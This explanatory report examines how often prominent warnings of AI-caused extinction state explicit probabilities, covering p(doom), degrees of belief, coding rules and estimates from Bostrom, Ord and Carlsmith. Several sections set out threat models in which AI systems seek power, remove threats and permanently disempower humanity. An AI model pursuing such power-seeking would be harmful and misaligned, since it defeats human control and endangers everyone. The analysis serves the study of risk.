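# How often prominent AI extinction warnings state explicit probabilities

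## The question and the background it needs

Only some prominent warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction state a probability. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, which the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces in full, gives no probability.

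Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). That estimate is an explicit probability, meaning a likelihood given as a number, in this case a lower bound.

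### What a number makes possible

Readers can compare Hubinger's figure with other estimates. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would also kill a billion people, and Hubinger's decade ends well before 2050, so anyone who accepts his figure must put the chance of a billion deaths by 2050 above 10%, more than twice what the forecasters allow. The 2023 statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability for any of them, so someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three could both have signed.

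Numbers also feed into decisions. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. His arithmetic follows an identity that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives for a loss L that is zero unless some event E happens:

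E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

The expected loss is the probability of the event, P(E), multiplied by the average loss if it happens. With a little over eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.001 lowers the expected loss by a little over eight million deaths. A warning that AI "could" kill everyone states the size of the loss but not P(E).

An explicit probability also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the danger, once put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%. He added that if someone could argue the probability down to under 1% or so, he would drop AI until people had dealt with the more realistic threats.

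Harford recounts the finding of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, that many experts make predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to account. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is not much of a test when the forecast is the death of everyone. The deadline is still useful, because it stops one person from arguing about the next decade while another argues about the next century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a single extinction probability informs a reader only when its time horizon, evidence, endpoint and assumptions about how people deploy AI are clear. Hubinger gave a horizon and an endpoint, but he did not say whether his figure assumes that companies carry on at their present pace.

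### Arguments from possibility and from probability

A possibilistic argument rests on what could happen, without any claim about how likely it is. A probabilistic argument rests on the likelihood. For a family leaving home for a fortnight in January, "The pipes could freeze, so turn off the water" is possibilistic. "Pipes in this street burst in about one winter in twenty, and repairs cost £4,000, so leaving the water on costs us £200 on average" is probabilistic. If turning off the water takes a minute, the possibilistic argument is enough. If it takes a plumber and £300, the family needs the probabilistic argument, which favours leaving the water on because £300 is more than the average loss of £200.

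Sociologists have argued over whether to think about large disasters in terms of probabilities or possibilities. Lee Clarke defended possibilities. In a passage quoted in Furedi's *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), Clarke observed that risks look safe to people who imagine the future in probabilities, but that "horrendous scenarios appear" when they think in possibilities. He took this as a reason to prepare for the worst, since modern technology exposes more and more people to global disasters. Furedi, by contrast, argued that people who ask only what can go wrong start to treat it as what is likely to go wrong, and base their policies on intuition instead of evidence. His examples were the panic over the millennium bug, a computer-date fault that many expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000, and the case for pre-emptive war in Iraq.

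Furedi and the environmentalists he criticised disagreed about whether anyone knows enough to calculate the probabilities. Furedi assumed that people can calculate probabilities and manage them. The environmentalists replied that the necessary information does not exist for vast and irreversible damage, and that a society that waits for it may wait too long. Warnings about AI do not fit neatly into either position, because the people who give probabilities of extinction have not calculated them from records as an insurer would.

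The word "risk" blurs the distinction further. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four senses in which analysts use it: an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A person can sign a sentence about "the risk of extinction" using the first sense, without having a figure in mind.

### Probability as a degree of belief

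The one-in-twenty figure for burst pipes is a frequency, which somebody could check against past winters. Hubinger's figure can't be checked this way, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI and no count of how many died out. It is a subjective probability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly a person believes that something will happen. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), such estimates reflect each person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well institutions can govern the technology and how it might fail. There is no standard method for combining those judgements.

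Philosophers use bets to define degrees of belief precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes in an event to degree 10% thinks 10 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1. Someone else might buy the ticket at 10 pence but refuse to sell it for less than 20 pence, and a range such as "10% to 20%" describes their belief better than a single number. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that the world will end, so philosophers ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone ever makes the bet.

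The betting test can also check whether probabilities are consistent. Suppose an author gives 10% to human extinction from AI, 10% to a future in which people survive under the permanent control of AI, and 15% to one or the other. The two outcomes can't both happen, so the last figure should be 20%. A bettor could sell the author a £1 ticket on each outcome for 10p and buy a £1 ticket on "either" from the author for 15p. The payouts would cancel whatever happened, so the bettor would keep the 5p difference. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the author had written only that each outcome "could" happen, there would be no prices to check for this kind of inconsistency.

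A belief can pass this test and still be wrong. One person can put the probability at 99% and another at 0.01%, and both may be perfectly consistent. In one large survey, researchers' answers to a question about extinction or comparable disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers', but they were also degrees of belief about something that has never occurred.

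Some philosophers add a rule that a rational person gives every possible event a probability above zero. Under that rule, someone who claims that AI could cause extinction is committed only to a probability above zero.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Many of the probabilities in circulation cover other outcomes as well as extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *existential risk*. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide totalitarian regime that could never fall would qualify, even with billions of people alive under it, and so would a collapse of civilisation from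 which nobody could recover. Kasirzadeh argues that such a collapse could also happen gradually, with smaller harms from AI weakening political and economic systems until a modest shock brought them down.

Writers disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, noted that the notion is not completely clear and surveyed definitions that might be useful. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides of the AI debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They proposed reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the AI debate is about extinction. Gowers uses "x-risk", a common abbreviation, in the same way. The researchers' survey asked more broadly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and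 severe disempowerment of the human species".

The meaning of a probability depends on how the outcome is defined. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe. If one person gives 10% for extinction and another gives 20% for existential catastrophe, they may still agree on the probability of each.

### The term p(doom)

The term p(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It follows the usual notation P(X) for the probability of X. Histories of the term usually credit it to the programmer Tim Tyler, who used it in May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in the dangers of AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that attention-seeking might be part of the answer,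 since people took notice when Martin Rees printed a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*.

For years, mostly LessWrong readers and AI researchers used the term p(doom). It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to speak publicly about the danger. By 2024, "What's your p(doom)?" was a conversation starter at parties around San Francisco, and an Australian rock band had named its record label p(doom) Records.

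The term reached mass news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public post saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS NewsHour reported the next day that the post had more than 70 million views, and later that week Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the figure at over 110 million. Coxon gave a deadline but no probability. Hubinger wrote his post in reply. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, joined in with a warning, quoted by Newport, of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", also without a number. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relayed the BBC's coverage, used Hubinger's figure in its headline and also reported his view that the risk from existing models was "low".

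News organisations now had to explain p(doom) to readers who had never seen the term. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defined it as a best guess and warned that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. According to the Axios account of the uproar, 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

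Hubinger's post drew attention partly because it contained a number. How often do prominent warnings of extinction from AI include an explicit probability? Has the share changed between 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and late 2026? Both questions cover books, research reports, joint statements, interviews and posts, and official and company documents. The published lists of famous people's p(doom) figures cannot answer either question, because their compilers include people who gave a figure and leave out those who warned without one.

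## Deciding what counts as a warning and as a stated probability

A fair count requires choosing the warnings first and then looking for numbers in them, whereas a list of p(doom) figures starts from the numbers. In a similar exercise, *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) tracked 50 words for probability through the key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies, from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with over 700 uses. The estimates are an official series, so there was little doubt about which documents to read. There is no official series of AI warnings, so a count of them needs rules for which ones to include.

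### What makes a text a warning

A text, which can be an interview, speech or post, counts as a warning if its author presents human extinction from AI, or a comparable catastrophe, as a reason for concern. Mentioning extinction is not enough. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative" and drew attention away from present problems. Her remark is not a warning, nor is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view, reported by Scribner, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A sceptic's estimate that the danger is 0.01% is also excluded, even though it is an explicit probability.

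A "comparable catastrophe" is any other existential catastrophe. This includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls permanent human disempowerment, in which people may live in material comfort but have lost any real influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. Mass unemployment does not qualify, nor does a cyberattack from which societies recover. Each warning is tagged "extinction" or "comparable" so that readers interested only in extinction can exclude the second group.

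### What makes a warning prominent

A warning is prominent if it passes any one of three tests:

- at least 100 people signed it;
- at least 100 scholarly works cite it;
- at least two news organisations with a national or international audience, not counting its original publisher, reported the warning itself.

Anyone can check these against a list of signatories, a citation index or a news archive. The thresholds are arbitrary, and 80 or 150 would work equally well.

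The news test may favour warnings with numbers, because a figure makes a good headline. ZMINA built its headline about Hubinger around his figure. But Coxon's post spread widely without one, and an interview in which an executive declined to give a figure also made a headline in August 2026. The bias is probably modest, but measuring it would require also collecting the warnings that nobody reported.

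A looser test would let in forum posts, minor podcasts and little-cited papers. Forum posts would probably raise the share of warnings with numbers, since LessWrong users were exchanging p(doom) figures long before newspapers printed them. Academic papers could lower it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for example, explicitly declines to estimate a probability of extinction. Posts are much easier to produce than papers, so a looser test would most likely raise the share.

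### Documents, speakers and occasions

The result also depends on what counts as one warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Amodei gave a figure of 25% at a conference in September 2025. In an interview reported by Royle (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Ibrahim said only "It's not zero".

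That makes three documents, one of which contains a number. If we count speakers instead, one in two has given a number. If we count each signature as a separate occasion, one occasion in four includes a number, and adding the statement's other signatures would bring the share close to zero.

The main count is by document, which includes interviews, speeches and posts. A joint statement counts once, however many people signed it. Counting by speaker would show only whether a person has ever given a number, and someone who gives fifty interviews has fifty chances to do so. Counting by occasion would let the most talkative people dominate, so a person who repeats an earlier warning unchanged adds nothing to the count, whether or not the warning includes a number. A revised estimate counts as new.

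Comparisons between venues have to allow for differences in length and placement, because a 400-page book has far more room for a probability than a 22-word statement, and a figure in a footnote counts as much as one in the first line.

### The coding categories

Every warning goes into the first category in the table that fits it.

| Category | What the author does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
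| Own estimate | Gives a point or a range as their own belief | "I'd say 15%" |
| Numerical bound | Gives a floor or a ceiling as their own belief | "over 10%" |
| Borrowed estimate | Cites another person's or a survey's number without adopting it | "a survey puts it at 5%" |
| Explicit refusal | Declines to give a number | "I don't have a figure" |
| Certainty in words | Treats the outcome as sure, without a number | "it will kill us all" |
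| Verbal probability only | Uses words of likelihood and nothing more | "could", "a real risk" |

The first two categories together are the warnings whose writers state their own probability. Borrowed estimates stay separate, because someone who cites a survey can always attribute the figure to its respondents. "One in ten" and "fifty-fifty" count as numbers.

The number must be a probability, and it must apply to the catastrophe. A deadline such as Coxon's therefore does not count. A book that gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date, but says only that such AI "could" destroy us, belongs in the last category.

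A separate tag marks estimates given in response to a question from an interviewer, a survey or an official, because people who answer "What's your p(doom)?" might never have offered a number unprompted.

### How readers understand words of probability

Research on how people understand probability words is a good reason not to convert them into figures, such as 70% for "likely" or 5% for "could".

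In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who served on the CIA board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had thought the phrase meant an attack was much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

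Kent proposed a scale on which "almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of several points. "Possible" would be kept off the scale and used for things that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and they were not to qualify it as a "serious" or "distinct" possibility. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that this gave language a false precision. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

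Kent's story concerns one phrase and a handful of officials. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people interpret the wording used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC attaches a numerical range to each of its phrases, so readers' estimates can be compared with the intended values. The researchers recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to show the probability they thought it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values they considered consistent with it.

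One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also consult the IPCC's table of meanings. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one. The next table compares the median answers of the two groups that saw numbers in the sentences with those of the two that didn't.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median, words only | Median, words and numbers |
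|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Double negatives may partly explain this, since three of the six sentences with these phrases contained a second negative ("very unlikely that hot extremes ... will not continue"). Participants also misread positive phrases, with a quarter taking "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the IPCC's table helped only a little.

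Budescu and a larger team later repeated the work with over 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, according to Fordham University. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 27% of those who saw the words alone understood them as the IPCC intended. Adding the percentages in brackets raised this to 40%. People again read high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. Budescu suspected that some participants had let their own opinions about the climate influence their answers, although the researchers had told them not to.

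The problem also arises outside climate science. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. They measured how much the range of probabilities each person took a phrase to mean overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for people who also saw the numbers in brackets. Linking to the official table, or showing the numbers when the reader hovered over the phrase, made little difference.

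None of these experiments used sentences about extinction. Wintle and colleagues note that people's readings of vague probabilities shift with the severity of the consequences, so the results may not carry over exactly. But readers who disagree about "likely" in a sentence on sea level would probably also disagree about "a real risk" in a sentence on the end of humanity. The coder therefore does not convert verbal probabilities into numbers. This applies even to "more likely than not", because in the first experiment only 40% of people without guidance gave a range entirely above 50%.

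### The four parts of a complete estimate

Budescu and colleagues also found that participants gave "likely" a higher probability when it referred to the loosely defined "most extreme hot nights" than when it referred to a sea-level rise of a stated height. "Doom" is a much looser description than either. Budescu and colleagues advised authors to define an event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it.

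A complete estimate of the risk from AI specifies the event, the time horizon, any condition, and whose belief it is. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum essay, explains that without the horizon and the condition, "p(doom)" can mean the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two people may think they disagree about whether superintelligence can be made safe when they actually disagree about how soon anyone can build it.

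The condition can change a figure by a large factor. Let S be the event that somebody builds superintelligence and E the event that AI causes extinction. Then

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)

Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance if superintelligence is built, gives superintelligence a 50% chance, and sees no risk otherwise, has

P(E) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.10

This person could truthfully tell one interviewer 20% and another 10%. If they also saw a 4% risk of extinction without superintelligence, the total would rise to 12%. The time horizon also changes the figure. If the same person gives superintelligence only a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, and sees no other risk, their probability of extinction in that decade is at most 5%.

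A conditional figure counts as an explicit probability, and the coder tags it with its condition. The coder does not convert it to an unconditional probability, because that would require guessing how likely the author thinks the condition is.

News reports often drop one of the four parts. Axios gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Royle gives the same range and adds "within just three decades". Elon Musk's figure is "as high as 20%" in one Axios article, which is an upper limit, but "around 20%" in another, which is a point estimate. The coding has to use the original words wherever they survive.

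### Hard cases

A numerical bound has to rule out something that a bare "could" allows. "Non-zero" does not, so it counts as words, even though it means "more than 0%". Kent observed that statisticians sometimes define "possible" the same way. Journalists can also replace a real bound with "non-zero". Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, when Hubinger had put his own estimate above 10%.

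Ibrahim's answer goes under explicit refusal, because she added that anything beyond "not zero" would be guessing. The answer from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, goes there too. In July 2025 an interviewer asked him for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, without mentioning AI. Hassabis replied that a number would imply precision "that is not there", then called the probability "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Hinton seems to have similar doubts about the evidence. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", but he gives a range, so his answer goes under own estimate. The categories record what people state, so two people with the same doubts can end up in different ones.

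"Everyone dies" comes from the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The full claim, as Lawfare quotes it, is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares repeated the conditions and added "anytime soon". The claim is worded as a certainty, but it is conditional. Coding it as 100% would be wrong because it contains no number and leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a system. A reader who accepted it completely and gave the condition a 60% chance would put extinction by that route at 60%.

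Amodei gave a probability of 25%, but it is unclear what event it covers. An interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could mean extinction, a permanent dictatorship or something from which people eventually recover. News organisations have since set the figure beside Hinton's estimate of extinction as if the two measured the same thing. This report records it as Amodei's own estimate, given in response to a question, with the tag "comparable", no horizon and no condition. "Really, really badly" counts as existential only because of the question he was asked, and the phrase would not have passed the first rule if he had used it unprompted.

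The last case is a letter that warns of losing control of AI but never mentions extinction. It counts as a warning, with the tag "comparable", if it describes humanity losing control of its future, which is a form of disempowerment. The letter need not say "permanently", because people seldom organise open letters about a loss of control they expect to be brief. A letter about a company losing control of one system does not count, because the company may be able to shut that system down. This is the most debatable inclusion. Each included letter that states no probability lowers the share of warnings that do, and readers who reject this reasoning can exclude these letters.

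## Books and research reports, from Superintelligence to Carlsmith and after

Three of the six main long works give the writer's own probability of catastrophe: Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The other three are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith has two rows in the table because he later revised his estimate.

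| Work | Category | Figure | What the figure or claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Borrowed estimate | 17.2% | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI exists |
| Russell, 2019 | Verbal probability only (provisional) | None | Loss of control to more intelligent machines |
| Ord, 2020 | Own estimate | About 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Own estimate | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
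| Carlsmith, revised 2022 | Numerical bound | Over 10% | The same |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Own estimate | About 3% | Takeover by misaligned AI this century |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Certainty in words (provisional) | None | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

If the notes of either book marked "provisional" contained an explicit probability, that book's category would change. The table omits two recent works of the same kind, RAND's 2025 report on extinction risk and Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, so it covers the years up to 2022 better than the years since.

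### Superintelligence and its survey

Bostrom based his case for danger on three claims. The first AI to far surpass humans might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it. Its goals need not resemble ours, because a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, even calculating the digits of pi. And almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats, which could include us. He concluded that existential catastrophe was "a plausible default outcome" of building superintelligence, and that humanity "could easily" become extinct soon afterwards. In the last chapter he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger, and called the chances that they would all put it down "almost negligible".

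In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom apologised for an "unsightly smudge" of qualifiers. He listed eight, from "possibly" to "almost certainly", and said he had placed each one deliberately. He also warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong, adding in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." Readers may not recover the distinctions he intended, because several of the qualifiers, such as "might" and "may", are vaguer than the phrases that people misread in the experiments on climate reports.

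The book's numbers for catastrophe come from a survey. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked respondents to assume that machines would some day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

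| Group | Responses | Response rate | Average for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

The paper gives the overall average as 18%, while an endnote in Bostrom's book gives 17.2%. Weighting the four averages by the number of responses produces 17.0%, so the book's figure looks like the right one. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, one of which was about the risks, supplied 42% of the responses. Without those responses, the average would be about 12%.

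Bostrom warned readers not to make much of the survey, given its small samples, its selection biases and the unreliability of subjective opinion. He concluded only that a wide range of outcomes, including some as bad as extinction, might have a significant chance of happening.

Unlike the respondents, Bostrom thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome "somewhat more likely than a more balanced outcome". That apparently puts the two extremes above 50% combined, compared with the respondents' 42%. But he did not say how he would divide that share between the best outcome and the worst, so his statement is consistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe or a 50% chance.

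Bostrom was more definite about timing. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, which left a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never. Bostrom called 10% too low, even for the chance that it would not arrive by 2100. He thus gave a numerical bound of his own for the technology's arrival, but not for catastrophe.

In an endnote about the poor record of expert forecasts, Bostrom wrote that refusing to give explicit probabilities would not solve the problem and would "just hide it from view". He recommended wider ranges instead. Yet he gave neither a number nor a range when he compared his own view of the outcome with the survey results. *Superintelligence* counts as a borrowed estimate because the 17.2% came from the survey's respondents. Bostrom helped run the survey, but he made clear that his own view was different.

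### Russell and Ord

In *Human Compatible*, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, called his central worry the "gorilla problem". The fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent, and the fate of humans could come to depend on more intelligent machines. The comparison illustrates how humans could lose control but doesn't indicate how likely that is. Russell had used similar language in a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, which Müller and Bostrom quote. The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last".

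Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, printed a table in *The Precipice* of his own estimates of the chance that each of a dozen or so dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and naturally arising pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. He put the total risk from all the dangers at about 1 in 6.

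Ord considers AI about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no probabilities from which to calculate such a ratio.

Ord claimed only to have the right order of magnitude, and said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI that gives a range from about 3% to 30%. He also argued that a sceptic who put the risk at 1 in 100 was not so far from his own view, since it would not take much evidence to move from one to the other. Bayes' rule shows how much:

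odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

To move the sceptic from odds of 1 to 99 to Ord's 1 to 9, the evidence would have to be eleven times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A medical test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 8% of healthy people provides evidence about that strong. Such evidence is common in medicine, but it may be hard to find for an event that has never happened.

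Ord's estimate has a clear time horizon, and he explained that it assumes people will respond as the dangers grow. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thought we would remove in time. Ord concentrated on an AI that seizes control. He also mentioned a slow slide into a future run by AI and deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, but did not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

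Within weeks of the book's publication, Aird announced a public collection of such figures in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). Others could add to the collection, and Aird also provided a spreadsheet for people who wanted to make their own.

Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged the risk from climate change lower and the risk from nuclear weapons higher. On AI, he described some developments that lowered the risk and others that raised it. The leading systems had changed from game-playing agents trained to defeat opponents to language models, which are not agents by nature and are trained on a vast amount of writing about human values. The scenario at the centre of his book therefore no longer applied directly. But the largest companies in the world had begun to race one another, which gave them a reason to cut corners on safety. A reader can't tell from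 the direction of these changes alone whether his estimate of 1 in 10 should go up or down.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's 1 in 10 is a single overall judgement. Carlsmith's April 2021 report, written while he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the question into steps so that readers can see where they disagree with him. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for them.

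The argument has six premises. Each probability after the first assumes that all earlier premises are true. The last column shows the probability that a premise and all those before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
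| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

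The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability:

P(1 to 6 all true) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × ... × P(6 | 1–5)

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514

Carlsmith rounds this to about 5%. The estimate is unconditional and complete. It gets the tag "comparable" because the event is permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

He explained each number briefly. He based the probability of premise 1 on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He gave premise 2 a high probability because planning and an understanding of the world help with many tasks, but left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would be enough.

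Premise 3 was harder to judge. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would be safe in all circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. Under premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to come first and make people more cautious, but he also expected some developers to take the risk anyway. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less severe than the end of human control, so in premise 5 he left a better than even chance that the world would recover. He admitted he had not thought much about premise 6.

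Since the total is a product, it changes in proportion to each premise. Doubling premise 3 to 80% doubles the total to about 10%, and doubling premise 5 as well brings it to about 21%. Making only premise 6 certain adds less than half a percentage point to the original total. Setting only premise 1 to 100% gives 7.9%, which is Carlsmith's implied probability of catastrophe if APS systems become possible by 2070.

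The same arithmetic shows which objections matter most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI governance and reviewed the report, thought it obvious that APS systems would be useful for some important purposes. Raising premise 2 to 99% for that reason increases the total only to 6.4%. Soares, another reviewer, doubted that many systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Raising premise 5 to 90% for that reason increases the total to 11.6%. Both reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith on more than one point, and Kokotajlo put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 65%, while Soares put it at over 77%.

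### Why Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound

Carlsmith's calculation covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. The full probability has another part:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all six true) + P(catastrophe and at least one false)

The second part can't be negative, so the full probability is at least 5%. In Carlsmith's examples of what it covers, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or systems that fall short of his definition might seek power. He said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

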